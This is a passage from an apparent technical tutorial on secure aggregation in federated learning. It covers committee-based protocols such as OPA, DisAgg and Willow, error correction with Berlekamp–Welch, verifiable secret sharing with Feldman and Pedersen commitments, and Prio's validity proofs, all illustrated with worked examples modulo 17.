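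The toy generator is insecure because a single known entry of the mask reveals the key. The version that Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou tested uses much longer keys and rounds the results, so finding the key requires solving a hard problem related to lattices. With 1,000 clients, the server's computation took 0.31 seconds.

A dishonest server could still ask the committee to open two different sums, then subtract one from the other. OPA therefore has each client include the current model and training step in what it encrypts for the committee, so the server cannot reuse the message later. To stop the server from giving committee members different lists of clients, the protocol sets the threshold above (m + t)/2, where m is the committee size and t is the number of dishonest members. The same condition protects pairwise masks against a lying server. OPA also requires that missing and dishonest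 members together make up less than a third of the committee.

### A committee that adds up the updates

In *DisAgg* (Mehmood, Tatsis and colleagues, 2026), each client encodes its update directly with Lagrange coded computing, without a mask or key, and sends one share to each committee member. The members add up the shares they receive, and the server interpolates the sum of the updates from their results. The shares' secrecy is unconditional, although they still travel through the server under ordinary encryption.

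Packing many entries into each share keeps traffic manageable. In one test with 10,000 clients and 10,000 parameters, each share packed 100 entries and the committee had 220 members, so a client sent about 2.2 times as many numbers as its update contains. The members are randomly chosen clients, and the protocol sets the thresholds so that the risk of too many colluding members and the risk of too many missing members are each below 2⁻⁴⁰. Like Flamingo and OPA, it requires colluding and missing members together to make up less than a third of the committee. The server must choose the members honestly, because it could otherwise pick clients it controls. If the server cannot be trusted, the parties need a shared source of randomness.

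With 100,000 clients and 100,000 parameters, DisAgg was 4.56 times faster than OPA. Mehmood and colleagues measured the computation times on one machine and estimated the communication times from typical 5G speeds. The table gives the times in seconds.

| Step | OPA | DisAgg |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | 51.0 | 14.0 |
| Client computation | 27.8 | 6.2 |
| Client communication | 6.9 | 13.6 |
| Committee computation | 0.2 | 18.8 |
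| Committee communication | 1.2 | 3.7 |
| Server computation | 211.2 | 8.9 |
| Total | 298.3 | 65.3 |

Most of DisAgg's gain over OPA comes from moving work off the server. In OPA, the server adds up 100,000 vectors of 100,000 entries each, while in DisAgg the committee does this on shares. A data centre could split these additions among many processors, which would reduce DisAgg's advantage.

DisAgg's speedup over OPA requires committee members to download much more data. An OPA committee member handles shares of a key with 2,048 numbers, however long the update is, while a DisAgg member handles shares of the updates themselves. For a million clients and a million parameters, Mehmood and colleagues estimate that DisAgg would be about 25 times faster than OPA. However, each committee member would have to download over 12 GB per training step, compared with 32 MB in OPA. At the assumed 20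 MB per second, downloading 12 GB takes ten minutes. They calculate that a larger committee could reduce the download to 269 MB, with DisAgg still three times faster than OPA. But by their formulas, each share would then have to pack about 59,000 entries, and the committee would need more members than there are entries in a share.

Slow clients can also cancel out DisAgg's advantage. In a test with 100 clients, a tenth of them on 3G connections, DisAgg was slower than OPA if the server waited for everyone. It was faster if the server treated the slow clients as missing, but doing so reduced the model's accuracy by about 1.5% after 30 training steps.

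### Can the server alter what clients send?

Willow, which appeared at the same 2025 conference as OPA, also lets each client send a single message. Its committee holds shares of a decryption key and stays the same throughout. According to Mehmood and colleagues, the committee needs two rounds of setup and two rounds at the end, one to decrypt the sum and one to recover the key shares of members that dropped out. The size of a client's message doesn't depend on the size of the committee. A separate group of verifiers checks the server's work.

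*TACITA* (Madathil, Lazzaretti and colleagues, 2025) objects that both Willow and OPA allow the server to manipulate the aggregation. Encryption that allows addition lets anyone combine encrypted numbers without reading them. Suppose one client's entry is 7 and the other clients' entries add up to 412. If the server could multiply the first client's encrypted entry by 1,000 before adding, the decrypted total would be 7,412, which reveals the 7. The paper concludes that the two protocols offer at best differential privacy, a weaker guarantee that including or excluding one person's data changes the result only a little.

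In TACITA, clients therefore sign their encrypted updates. The signatures can be combined into a short signature on the sum, which proves that the server added up exactly what the clients sent. A threshold of key holders must cooperate to decrypt the sum. The size of each client's message doesn't depend on the number of clients. Madathil and colleagues describe the need for a public-key registry as a tradeoff for full privacy, but OPA also relies on such a registry or on authenticated connections.

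OPA's precautions address part of the problem by limiting which clients the committee counts and how often it counts them. But they were designed to stop the server from opening several sums, while the objection concerns changes to the messages that go into a single sum.

Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2026), three of whom had worked on Willow, came closest to replying on its behalf in *WillowFold*. They found a gap in Willow's security proof. Clients attach zero-knowledge proofs to their encrypted updates to show that the updates are valid without revealing them. The original argument did not rule out that an attacker could turn someone else's encrypted update into a related one with a valid proof, without knowing what it contained. *WillowFold* shows that the proofs must be of a stronger kind, which only someone who knows the contents can produce, even after seeing other clients' proofs.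 This repair applies to Willow and does not answer the objection to OPA.

WillowFold also reduces the work of checking the server. In Willow, the total work of checking grows in proportion to the number of clients, which is a burden when phones do the checking. WillowFold's server instead keeps a short proof that its running total is correct and extends it as new updates arrive. With 8 million clients, the proof was smaller than 60 KB and took less than a second to check, an improvement of about 100,000 times over Willow. The server also stores only 4 bytes per client instead of 1.5 KB, or 32 MB instead of about 12 GB for 8 million clients.

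## When parties return false values

Lagrange's formula gives a polynomial through any d + 1 values, whether or not they are true. Parties 1 and 2, who hold the shares 8 and 11 modulo 17, recover the secret as 2·8 − 11 = 5. If party 2 reports 15 instead of 11, the formula gives 1. Adding e to the second share lowers the result by e. Party 1 cannot detect the change, because every pair of shares belongs to some secret. Party 2 knows the result is 4 too low, so it alone can recover the secret.

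One party can deceive any number of others by changing its share, as Tompa and Woll showed in *How To Share a Secret with Cheaters* (1988). When T + 1 parties pool their shares, the dishonest one finds a polynomial of degree at most T that equals −1 at the point 0 and zero at the other parties' points. It adds this polynomial's value at its own point to its share, which lowers the recovered secret by 1. Using a larger prime does not prevent this. If only the numbers from 0 to 999 are valid secrets, a random false result would stand out in a large field, but a result that is off by 1 looks valid unless the secret was 0.

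The attack depends on knowing the other parties' points, so Tompa and Woll have the dealer give each party a random point to keep secret along with its share. With M valid secrets, T dishonest parties can then deceive an honest one with probability at most (M − 1)·T/(p − T − 1). For 1,000 secrets, T = 5 and a 61-bit prime, this is about 2 in 10¹⁵. No scheme can reduce the probability to zero. Since T shares reveal nothing about the secret, every wrong secret must be consistent with the honest party's share and some set of T false shares, and the dishonest parties might guess such a set.

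Even if the honest party detects the fraud, the dishonest parties have already seen its share and can compute the secret. To prevent this, the dealer can hide the secret at a random position in a sequence of dummy values and share each value separately. The parties open the values one at a time and stop at the first that is not a dummy. To learn the secret alone, the dishonest parties have to guess its position before they see it. With 100 positions, they succeed about 1% of the time.

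### Detecting errors and correcting them

Extra shares make false values detectable without secret points. Any two different valid lists of N values differ in at least N − d places, so up to N − d − 1 false values cannot turn one valid list into another. Anyone can detect them by checking whether all N values lie on one polynomial of degree at most d.

This check does not show which values are false. If three parties report 8, 6 and 14 as shares on a line, at least one share is wrong, because no line modulo 17 passes through all three. The line 10 − 2x fits the first two, 5 + 3x fits the first and third, and 7 + 8x fits the last two. The secret could be 10, 5 or 7, depending on which party's share is false.

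To correct up to A false values, the parties need N ≥ d + 2A + 1. Suppose two polynomials f and g, each of degree at most d, both match all but at most A of the N reported values. Then f and g agree on at least N − 2A points. If N − 2A is at least d + 1, they must be the same polynomial, so the correct polynomial is uniquely determined.

With one value fewer, N = d + 2A, correction can fail. Suppose two polynomials, f and g, agree at exactly d of the points, and the reported values match f at half of the other 2A points and g at the rest. Each polynomial then differs from the reported values at exactly A points, so no computation can determine which is correct.

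The parties can therefore always correct up to (N − d − 1)/2 errors, rounded down, which is about half the number they can detect. With five shares on a line, they can detect three false shares but correct only one. Each missing share reduces N by one, while correcting each false share requires two extra values, which is why the condition for Lagrange coded computing (LCC) contains S + 2A.

### The Berlekamp–Welch algorithm

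A coordinator could look for the false values by leaving out each possible group of A parties in turn. If ten of 100 answers are false, there are about 17 trillion such groups. The Berlekamp–Welch algorithm avoids this search by solving a system of linear equations.

It uses an unknown polynomial E, the error locator, which is zero at the point of every false value. Let f be the polynomial the parties want to recover, and let Q be the product E·f. If yᵢ is the value reported at xᵢ, then

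yᵢ·E(xᵢ) = Q(xᵢ)

at every point. Where the report is true, yᵢ equals f(xᵢ). Where it is false, both sides are zero.

Suppose five parties report 8, 6, 14, 0 and 3 at the points 1 to 5, and at most one share is false. The locator then has the form x + e, and Q has degree at most 2. The equations give

Q(1) = 8(1 + e), Q(2) = 6(2 + e), Q(3) = 14(3 + e), Q(4) = 0, Q(5) = 3(5 + e).

For any polynomial of degree at most 2, the value at 4 is the value at 1, minus three times the value at 2, plus three times the value at 3. Substituting the expressions above gives, modulo 17, 98 + 32e = 0, which reduces to 13 + 15e = 0, so e = 15. The locator is x + 15, which equals x − 2 modulo 17, so party 2 returned the false share.

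The values of Q at 1, 2 and 3 are 9, 0 and 14, which determine Q(x) = 3x² + 16x + 7. Dividing this by x − 2 gives 3x + 5, so the secret is 5. The fifth equation holds, since Q(5) and 3·(5 − 2) are both 9.

For larger A, the locator E has A unknown coefficients and Q has d + A + 1. The coordinator can solve the equations by Gaussian elimination. If there are fewer than A errors, the equations have several solutions, but all give the same quotient Q/E. For any two solutions (E, Q) and (E*, Q*), the products Q·E* and Q*·E agree at all N points, because both equal yᵢ·E(xᵢ)·E*(xᵢ). Their degree is at most d + 2A, which is less than N, so they are the same polynomial, and Q/E = Q*/E*.

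The guarantee no longer holds when more than A values are false. Suppose the true shares are 8, 11, 14, 0 and 3, and parties 2, 3 and 4 agree to report 6, 4 and 2 instead. Four of the five reports lie on the line 10 − 2x, so the algorithm returns 10 as the secret and identifies party 5, which was honest, as the source of the only error.

### How many honest parties a secret needs

In Shamir's scheme, hiding a secret from T colluding parties requires a polynomial of degree T. If up to T parties may also report false shares, then d = A = T, and the condition for correction becomes N ≥ 3T + 1.

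No other scheme can guarantee recovery with fewer parties. Suppose T = 1 and three parties hold the shares 8, 11 and 14 of the secret 5. Party 2's share, 11, must be consistent with every secret when seen alone. For example, it also lies on the line 1 + 5x, which gives the three parties 6, 11 and 16. If the parties report 8, 11 and 16, either party 3 is lying and the secret is 5, or party 1 is lying and the secret is 1. The same argument applies to any scheme with three groups of T parties.

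Accepting a tiny chance of error lowers the requirement to 2T + 1, as Rabin and Ben-Or showed in *Verifiable Secret Sharing and Multiparty Protocols with Honest Majority* (1989). Their method lets each party check the others' shares without the unproven assumptions that digital signatures rely on. For a share s, an honest dealer picks a random number y and a random non-zero number b, and computes c = s + b·y. The dealer gives s and y to the share's holder, and b and c to the party that will check it. When the holder later reveals s and y, the checker accepts the share only if c = s + b·y.

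For party 2's share, 11, the dealer might pick b = 4 and y = 6, so c = 11 + 4·6 = 35, which is 1 modulo 17. Party 1 receives b = 4 and c = 1 but learns nothing about the share, because every possible share fits these numbers with exactly one y. To pass off 15 as its share, party 2 must report y = 5, since 15 + 4·5 is also 1 modulo 17. But party 2 does not know b, and each of the 16 possible values of b requires a different y, so it succeeds with probability 1/16, or 1/(p − 1) in general.

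The dealer prepares separate numbers for every pair of parties. Each honest party then discards the shares that fail its checks and interpolates from any T + 1 that pass. With 2T + 1 parties, the T + 1 honest ones supply enough shares. With only 2T, the T dishonest parties could refuse to answer, and the remaining T shares would reveal nothing about the secret. Rabin and Ben-Or extended the result to dishonest dealers and to computation on shares, provided every party can broadcast to all the others. They note that a broadcast channel alone does not make error-free protocols possible once a third of the parties are dishonest.

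### Computing on shares requires more honest parties

The dealer cannot authenticate in advance a result that a worker has yet to compute. A coordinator that collects such results has to rely on error correction. Since applying a function f to the shares raises the degree to deg(f)·T, correcting A errors requires

N ≥ deg(f)·T + 2A + 1.

With five parties and T = 1, the coordinator can correct one false share of a sum or of a product of two secrets. For a product of three secrets, it can detect one false share but not correct it.

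The number of honest parties must therefore exceed the number of dishonest ones by at least deg(f)·T + 1. For T = A = 10, 21 of 31 parties must be honest to compute a sum, 31 of 41 for a product of two secrets, and 91 of 101 for a product of eight. In LCC, K + T − 1 replaces T.

### Fewer than two extra workers per dishonest one

The factor of two in these conditions applies when the coordinator checks one list of numbers at a time, has no other information about the results, and receives the worst possible false values. Dropping any of these assumptions can reduce the number of extra workers needed.

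A coordinator can check a worker's matrix multiplication with far less work than repeating it. In Freivalds' check, the coordinator picks a secret random vector r and computes s = rX once. When a worker returns ŷ as its value for Xb, the coordinator compares r·ŷ with s·b. If X has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, this comparison takes about 2,000 multiplications instead of the million needed to recompute Xb.

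For example, let X have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let b = (5, 6). Modulo 17, the correct product is (0, 5). With r = (2, 7), the coordinator gets s = (6, 15) and s·b = 1. The correct answer passes, since 2·0 + 7·5 = 35, which is 1 modulo 17. The false answer (1, 5) gives 3 and fails. A false answer passes only if the dot product of its error and r is zero modulo p, which happens with probability 1/p when the worker knows nothing about r.

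Tang, Gangwani and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Verifiable Coded Computing*, combined this check with LCC. The coordinator discards answers that fail, so a dishonest worker costs no more than a missing one:

N ≥ (K + T − 1)·deg(f) + S + A + 1.

With K = 4, T = 1, S = 2, A = 3 and a function of degree 2, this method needs 14 workers instead of 17. The coordinator can also check each answer as it arrives, while LCC has to wait for N − S answers before it starts decoding. In tests with logistic regression, training was up to 4.2 times faster than with LCC. The method assumes a trusted coordinator that keeps r secret. It applies to any polynomial in principle, but it works best for matrix products, which take little computation to check.

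*Verifiable Coded Computation of Multiple Functions* (2022) describes a check for more general computations. The coordinator builds a random secret key into an additional sharing polynomial. It then computes two values from the workers' responses and uses the key to test whether the result is correct. The check gives the workers additional tasks, but the coordinator does not have to wait for more workers to respond.

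Workers usually return long vectors, and a dishonest worker may corrupt many entries of its vector. Decoding the entries together requires fewer extra workers than decoding each one separately. In separate decoding, each dishonest worker adds two unknowns per entry, its identity and the size of its error. When L entries are decoded together, the identity is the same in all of them, so each dishonest worker adds L + 1 unknowns instead of 2L. Each extra worker supplies L equations, so the number of extra workers needed per dishonest worker falls from two to (L + 1)/L, which is 1.001 for a thousand entries.

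This works with high probability if the errors are random. But dishonest workers that coordinate can add the same errors to every entry, and the extra equations then only repeat the first ones. Tang and colleagues mention earlier work that assumed random errors, but their own check also covers errors an attacker chooses.

*List decoding.* When there are too many errors for a unique answer, a decoder can return all the polynomials that match enough of the values. For the reports 8, 6 and 14, with at most one error, it returns the lines 10 − 2x, 5 + 3x and 7 + 8x. If the coordinator computes the value at 4 itself and gets 0, only 5 + 3x remains.

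In this small case, a fourth share from a worker would have been equally useful if it were true. The advantage is larger when many workers are dishonest. Guruswami and Sudan's 1999 method efficiently finds every polynomial that matches more than √(N·d) of the values. With N = 100 and d = 25, it can handle 49 errors, compared with 37 for ordinary decoding. *List-Decodable Coded Computing* (2021) uses this approach to exceed the usual limit on dishonest workers, but the coordinator needs side information to identify the correct result. According to Tang and colleagues, the decoding time grows with the square of the number of workers, while for LCC it grows almost linearly.

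### False answers in approximate computing

False answers are harder to find when the function is not a polynomial, because even the honest answers do not lie exactly on a low-degree polynomial. ApproxIFER, the prediction service built on Berrut's formula, locates the false answers and excludes them. But it requires the number of dishonest workers in advance, and excluding answers leaves fewer for reconstructing the results.

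*Robust Berrut-Approximated Coded Computing via Discrete Cosine Transforms* corrects the false answers instead. It places the workers at a different set of Chebyshev points, so that the honest answers are close to a codeword of an error-correcting code for real numbers. They differ from it by the part of the function that the code cannot represent, which the decoder treats as noise while it searches for larger errors. The designer must choose the code's size carefully, because both this unrepresented part and rounding errors make false answers harder to locate. If the coordinator suspects certain workers, it can improve accuracy further by choosing which points to give them.

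In October 2026, Moradi and colleagues took another approach, which limits the effect of false answers without identifying the dishonest workers. The coordinator fits their smoothing spline to all the answers. With missing workers, the penalty λ on bending could be zero, but with false answers it must be positive, because otherwise the curve would pass through those too. A larger λ makes the curve stiffer, so a few false answers cannot pull it far, but the curve also follows the true answers less closely.

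For smooth functions, Moradi and colleagues proved that the squared error has two main parts. One comes from the stiffness of the curve and is proportional to λ^(3/4). The other comes from the false answers and is proportional to (A/N)²·λ^(−1/2). The two parts are the same size when λ is proportional to (A/N)^(8/5), which makes the total squared error of order (A/N)^(6/5). If the number of dishonest workers, A, stays at ten while the total, N, grows from 1,000 to 10,000, the bound falls by a factor of about 16. The guarantee assumes false answers stay within a known range, which the coordinator can enforce by cutting off anything outside it.

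The error does not approach zero if the A dishonest workers make up a fixed fraction of all N workers. Every value on the spline is a weighted sum of the answers, with weights that add up to 1. The A largest weights, in absolute value, therefore add up to at least A/N. An attacker who controls the workers with those weights can always shift one result by at least A/N times the largest permitted answer. Moradi, Akbarinodehi and Maddah-Ali (2025) had already proved more generally, in *General Coded Computing*, that for some smooth functions no choice of smooth encoding and decoding curves makes the error vanish when a fixed fraction of workers is dishonest.

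LCC, by contrast, gives exact results when a fixed fraction of workers is dishonest, as long as enough are honest. However, decoding with splines takes time proportional to the number of workers and inputs, while ApproxIFER's error-locating step can take time proportional to N³ for each output entry.

### When most of the workers are dishonest

If at least half of the workers are dishonest, they can submit a false result with as much support as the true one, and no decoder can tell from the answers alone which result is true. The coordinator can still detect that something is wrong as long as at least d + 1 workers are honest. But dishonest workers can exploit this, since a single false answer may be enough to make the coordinator reject all the answers.

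Freivalds' check still works here because it tests each answer separately. In the example with K = 4, T = 1 and a function of degree 2, any nine honest answers are enough, however many workers are dishonest. Cryptographic proofs can cover other computations, but producing a proof can take more work than the computation itself. Optimistic verification accepts a result unless someone objects. If someone does, the two sides narrow their dispute to the first step on which they disagree, and only that step is recomputed. The period for objections may last several days, and honest workers whose rounding differs slightly can appear to contradict each other.

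*Game of Coding* (Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali, 2024) assumes instead that a dishonest worker wants the result to be wrong but also wants the coordinator to accept it. The paper considers systems that pay anonymous workers through a blockchain, where nobody can guarantee an honest majority but workers receive a reward only if the coordinator accepts their answers.

In the simplest version, the coordinator asks one honest and one dishonest worker for the same number. The honest report is off by at most Δ, for example because of rounding. The coordinator announces a threshold η. If the reports differ by at most η·Δ, it accepts them and uses their midpoint. The dishonest worker knows the threshold and the true number but not the honest worker's error. Moving its report further from the truth increases the error in the midpoint if the coordinator accepts, but also makes rejection more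 likely.

Take Δ = 1, with the honest error equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1. At η = 2, the coordinator would always accept two honest reports. If the dishonest worker adds 2 to the true number, the coordinator accepts only when the honest error is positive, which happens half the time. The midpoint of the two reports is then 1 to 1.5 too high.

A stricter threshold gives more accurate results but more rejections, and the best choice depends on how much each side values acceptance. The tutorial *Game of Coding* (Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali, 2026) calculates the outcome for one set of preferences. At a threshold of η = 2, the coordinator accepts 37% of the time, with a mean squared error of 2.10. Its best threshold is η = 6.75, which raises acceptance to 80.7% and the mean squared error to 10.07. The typical error is then about 3.2, more than three times the largest honest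 error. The coordinator prefers this outcome only because the example assumes it values acceptance highly.

Creating more fake workers does not help the attacker. With several workers, the coordinator looks only at the highest and lowest reports, so reports between them change nothing. The attacker's best outcome therefore depends on the number of honest workers but not on the number of dishonest ones.

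Later papers removed several restrictions of the original game, in which the coordinator had to know what the attacker wanted. *Game of Coding With an Unknown Adversary* (2025) gives a method for finding a nearly optimal threshold without this knowledge. *Learning from Acceptance* (2026) also counts the losses while the coordinator is still learning. The coordinator sees only whether it accepted or rejected each set of reports, yet its average loss per round relative to the best threshold approaches zero. *Game of Coding for Vector-Valued Computations* (Akbari Nodehi, Moradi and colleagues, 2026) solves the game with two workers for vectors such as gradients.

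An attacker might also adapt its lie to the number being computed, for example by distorting large gradients more than small ones. In *Game of Coding under Computation-Dependent Adversarial Noise*, Akbari Nodehi and Maddah-Ali (2026) proved that this gains the attacker nothing. The chance of acceptance and the size of the error depend only on how far the reports are from the true number, not on the number itself. The attacker could therefore get exactly the same results by ignoring the true number and drawing its lies from the average mixture of those it would have used.

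Training a model requires many such rounds, and the best threshold changes between them. Early in training, the gradient is large compared with the errors, so the coordinator can accept less accurate reports and make faster progress. Near the end, the gradient is small and the same errors would overwhelm it. In *VISTA*, Akbari Nodehi, Mohajer and colleagues (2026) therefore start with a loose threshold and tighten it as the gradient shrinks. They proved that training converges at essentially the same rate as ordinary stochastic gradient descent, assuming that the coordinator knows the size of the current gradient. In the experiments, the coordinator estimated that size from earlier rounds. With one honest and one dishonest worker, the method outperformed every fixed threshold tested, including on ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million parameters.

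The proof for VISTA assumes that the attacker considers only the current round. Such an attacker does best by pushing the result up or down with equal probability, so the errors cancel out on average. An attacker that plans across rounds could push every result in the same direction and gradually steer the model. The approach also depends on the attacker wanting its reward. A competitor that only wants to stop the training can send absurd reports in every round, and the coordinator will reject them all.

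## When clients deal bad shares or harmful updates

In federated learning, every client that secret-shares its update is a dealer, and it can cheat in two ways. It can hand out shares that do not lie on one polynomial of the right degree, so they do not determine a single secret. Or it can correctly share an update designed to damage the model.

### Shares that fit no polynomial

Suppose a client is meant to share the number 5 among three parties with the line 5 + 3x modulo 17. The correct shares are 8, 11 and 14, but the client sends 15 to party 3. Parties 1 and 2 then recover 2·8 − 11 = 5, parties 2 and 3 recover 3·11 − 2·15 = 3, and parties 1 and 3 recover 13. The result depends on which two parties answer, even though all three report what they received.

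Error correction is of limited help because in secure aggregation the server decodes the sums of the clients' shares rather than each client's shares separately. With five parties and shares that lie on a line, the server can correct one wrong sum. If three clients each send one bad share to a different party, three of the five sums are wrong and decoding fails.

Verifiable secret sharing lets the parties check that a dealer's shares all lie on one polynomial of the right degree, without learning the secret. Chor, Goldwasser, Micali and Awerbuch introduced the idea in 1985.

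### Commitments to the coefficients

In Feldman's method, published in 1987, the dealer also broadcasts a commitment to each coefficient, a number that fixes the coefficient without showing it directly. The commitment to a coefficient a is g^a modulo a second, larger prime. The number g must satisfy g^p = 1 modulo that prime, so that exponents, like the shares, can be reduced modulo p. For p = 17, the second prime can be 103 and g can be 8.

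For the line 5 + 3x, the commitments are 8⁵ = 14 and 8³ = 100 modulo 103. Multiplying powers of 8 adds their exponents, so any party can use the commitments to compute 8 raised to its correct share. Party 2 should receive 5 + 3·2 = 11. It computes 14·100² = 23, which matches 8¹¹. Party 3, which received 15, computes 14·100³ = 34, but 8¹⁵ is 66, so its share is bad.

The dealer publishes only T + 1 commitments, which describe a polynomial of degree at most T. Every share that passes the check lies on this polynomial. A party with a bad share complains, and the dealer must then publish the disputed share for everyone to check. If more than T parties complain, at least one of them is honest, so the other parties exclude the dealer.

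The first commitment is g^s, where s is the secret, so anyone who suspects that s is 5 can check the guess against 8⁵. This is harmless if the secret is a long random key and finding exponents is infeasible, the same kind of assumption that Diffie–Hellman key exchange relies on. But the entries of a model update have few possible values. If each entry is a whole number from −1,024 to 1,024, an attacker can compute all 2,049 powers once and then look up every entry of every update.

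Pedersen's variant closes this gap by adding a second base h and a random exponent r, so the commitment to a is g^a·h^r. With g = 8 and h = 9, committing to 5 with r = 1 gives 14·9 = 126, or 23 modulo 103. Committing to 0 with r = 16 also gives 23, and every value from 0 to 16 gives 23 with exactly one exponent. The commitment therefore reveals nothing about the value, however much computing power an attacker has. The dealer shares the random exponents with a second polynomial, so each party receives two numbers and checks them together.

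In exchange, the check now relies on the dealer being unable to solve a hard problem. A dealer who knows that 9 = 8⁶ can find an exponent to match any value and so pass off inconsistent shares. Someone who solves the problem years later can read old secrets from Feldman's commitments but not from Pedersen's, and a solution found after the training round comes too late to help a dealer cheat in it.

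Both methods need T + 1 commitments for every entry of the update. With T = 7 and a million entries, that is 8 million commitments, or 256 MB at 32 bytes each, for a 4 MB update. With 40 clients, each client must also check a million shares from each of the 39 others, which takes at least 39 million exponentiations. *Armadillo* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a server needs 40 seconds for 1.6 million exponentiations. At that speed, each client's checks would take 16 minutes, and a phone would be slower.

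A vector commitment is much shorter because it covers a whole list of numbers at once, by multiplying together powers of many bases. In *ByzSecAgg* (2023), each client cuts its update into K parts and broadcasts 3K + 4T − 1 vector commitments, regardless of the update's length. With K = 4 and T = 7, that is 39 commitments instead of 8 million.

### Checking shares without a hard problem

The parties can also check the shares by comparing notes, if the dealer uses a polynomial in two variables. The polynomial has degree at most T in each variable, and the secret is its value at (0, 0). For T = 1 and the secret 5, the dealer might choose

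S(x, y) = 5 + 3x + 4y + 2xy modulo 17.

Party i receives the two lines S(i, y) and S(x, i). Party 1 gets 8 + 6y and 9 + 5x, and party 2 gets 11 + 8y and 13 + 7x. The shares of the secret are the values S(i, 0), which are 8 and 11 as before. Each pair of parties has two values in common. Parties 1 and 2 can both compute S(1, 2) = 3 and S(2, 1) = 2, so they can compare these values without learning anything new.

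Suppose the dealer again wants to give party 3 the share 15. Party 3's line in y has to match party 1's value S(3, 1) = 7 and party 2's value S(3, 2) = 0. The only line that does is 14 − 7y, which gives the correct share, 14, at y = 0.

Secrecy is unconditional. The example polynomial has four coefficients, and party 1's two lines give it only three independent equations, so each possible secret fits exactly one polynomial. For any T, the polynomial has (T + 1)² coefficients, and T colluding parties have one fewer independent equation than that.

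If two parties disagree, however, either of them or the dealer could be lying. Resolving such disputes with certainty requires a broadcast channel and at least 3T + 1 parties. The method also requires a lot of communication and computation for long vectors. With 40 clients and T = 7, the dealer sends each party 15 numbers per entry instead of one, and the 780 pairs of clients then make 1,560 comparisons per entry. If all 40 clients share a million entries each, that is about 62 billion comparisons per training round.

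### Correct shares of a harmful update

These checks test only the shares, so a client that correctly shares an absurd number passes them all. Suppose two clients share 2 and 5. A third client that can guess these numbers can make the average −10 by sharing −37, since (2 + 5 − 37)/3 = −10.

A server that can read the individual updates can simply compare them and discard −37 because it is far from 2 and 5. Secure aggregation prevents this by hiding the individual updates. The server can recover some protection if each client proves that its hidden update obeys a public rule, or if the clients compare the updates while they remain split into shares.

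### Proving that a hidden input is valid

*Prio* (2017), by Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, describes a system in which a small number of servers collect statistics from many clients. Each client splits its value into additive shares, one per server. Each server publishes only the total of the shares it receives, and these totals add up to the sum of all clients' values. As long as one server is honest, the servers learn nothing else about the individual values. Without further checks, though, a client that should send 0 or 1 could send any number.

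Prio therefore has each client attach a proof that its value obeys a public rule. The rule is a circuit, a fixed sequence of additions and multiplications. Servers can add shares without help, so the proof only has to cover the circuit's M multiplications.

Suppose clients give ratings of 0, 1 or 2. A rating x is valid if x(x − 1)(x − 2) = 0. Checking this takes two multiplications, first x by x − 1 and then the result by x − 2. For x = 2, these give 2·1 = 2 and 2·0 = 0.

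The client places the left-hand inputs on a polynomial f, so f(1) = 2 and f(2) = 2, and the right-hand inputs on a polynomial g, so g(1) = 1 and g(2) = 0. It picks the values at 0 at random, say f(0) = 4 and g(0) = 6. Interpolation gives

f(t) = t² − 3t + 4 and g(t) = 2t² − 7t + 6.

Their product modulo 17 is

h(t) = 2t⁴ + 4t³ + t² + 5t + 7.

The polynomial h has values h(1) = 2 and h(2) = 0, which are the outputs of the two multiplications. The client sends each server additive shares of x, f(0), g(0) and the coefficients of h.

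The servers can compute their shares of f and g themselves, so they do not need to trust the client for them. They subtract to get shares of x − 1 and x − 2 from their shares of x. Their shares of h(1) are shares of the first multiplication's output, which is an input to the second. Each server then has shares of every input and can interpolate its shares of f and g alone, because interpolation is a weighted sum. Apart from the two random values, the client can lie only about h.

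One server then picks a random number r, and the servers together test whether f(r)·g(r) = h(r). If r = 5, then f(r) = 14, g(r) = 4 and h(r) = 5, and the test passes because 14·4 = 56, which is 5 modulo 17.

The servers have to carry out this multiplication on shares too. For this they use a technique of Donald Beaver's, which needs shares of two random numbers a and b and of their product c. To multiply u by v, the servers publish u − a and v − b, which look random, and use the identity

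uv = (u − a)(v − b) + (u − a)·b + (v − b)·a + c.

Every term is now a public number, a share, or a share times a public number. In Prio, the client supplies a, b and c. Finally, the servers publish their shares of two values, the difference between the two sides and the last output, and accept the rating if both values are zero.

A client that submits the rating 5 has true outputs 5·4 = 3 and 3·3 = 9 modulo 17. To pass the last check, it must send a false h with h(2) = 0. If it leaves h(1) = 3 unchanged, the servers compute f(2)·g(2) = 9, so f·g and h are different polynomials. The two polynomials differ for any false proof. At the first multiplication whose claimed output is false, the servers have the true inputs because all earlier outputs are true, so the product of the inputs differs from the claimed output.

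The chance that the servers miss the difference follows from the number of roots a polynomial can have. Both f and g pass through M + 1 points, so their degree is at most M, and f·g − h has degree at most 2M. The servers actually test t·(f·g − h), whose degree is at most 2M + 1. A non-zero polynomial of that degree has at most 2M + 1 roots, so a random r hits one with probability at most

(2M + 1)/p.

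In the toy example this is 5/17, which is far too high. With about 2¹²⁸ field elements and a million multiplications, it is about 2⁻¹⁰⁷.

The extra factor t guards against a client that supplies a false product c, which shifts the test result by a constant. Without t, if f·g − h were itself a constant, the client could choose the shift to cancel it. After multiplication by t, no constant shift can cancel the whole polynomial. The client also can't choose a shift to cancel the polynomial's value at r, because it has to choose the shift before it knows r.

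The servers exchange only a few numbers per client, however long the rule is, and nobody computes exponentiations. The client's upload grows with the number of multiplications in the rule, M, because each server receives 2M + 6 numbers for the proof. To show that a million entries each fit into 16 bits, a client must prove that 16 million bits are each 0 or 1, and at 128 bits per number, each server's part of the proof would take 512 MB. A bound on the sum of the squared entries needs little more than one multiplication per entry, so each server's part would take about 32 MB. The proof only protects the total if all servers are honest, because a dishonest server can make the others reject a valid input.

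Prio is also the basis of a proposed internet specification. *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (Barnes, Cook and colleagues, 2026) defines a general-purpose version called Prio3, along with Poplar1, a protocol for finding the most common values. The document was still a draft at its 22nd revision, dated 14 August 2026. It comes from a research group of the Internet Research Task Force, and Barnes and colleagues intend it as an informational document, not a formal standard. The Distributed Aggregation Protocol (DAP) builds on it and, according to the Internet Engineering Task Force's *DAP-Taskprov* (2026), also sets how the servers group clients' reports into batches and the minimum batch size.

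Prio needs at least two servers that do not collude, while federated learning usually has one. EIFFeL (2022) needs only one server because the other clients check the proofs, using Shamir's scheme instead of additive shares. *PriRoAgg* (2024) extends the proofs to Lagrange coded computing. Ma and colleagues consider EIFFeL too demanding for phones, because each client's work grows with the length of the update times the square of the number of clients.

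### Selecting updates by their distances

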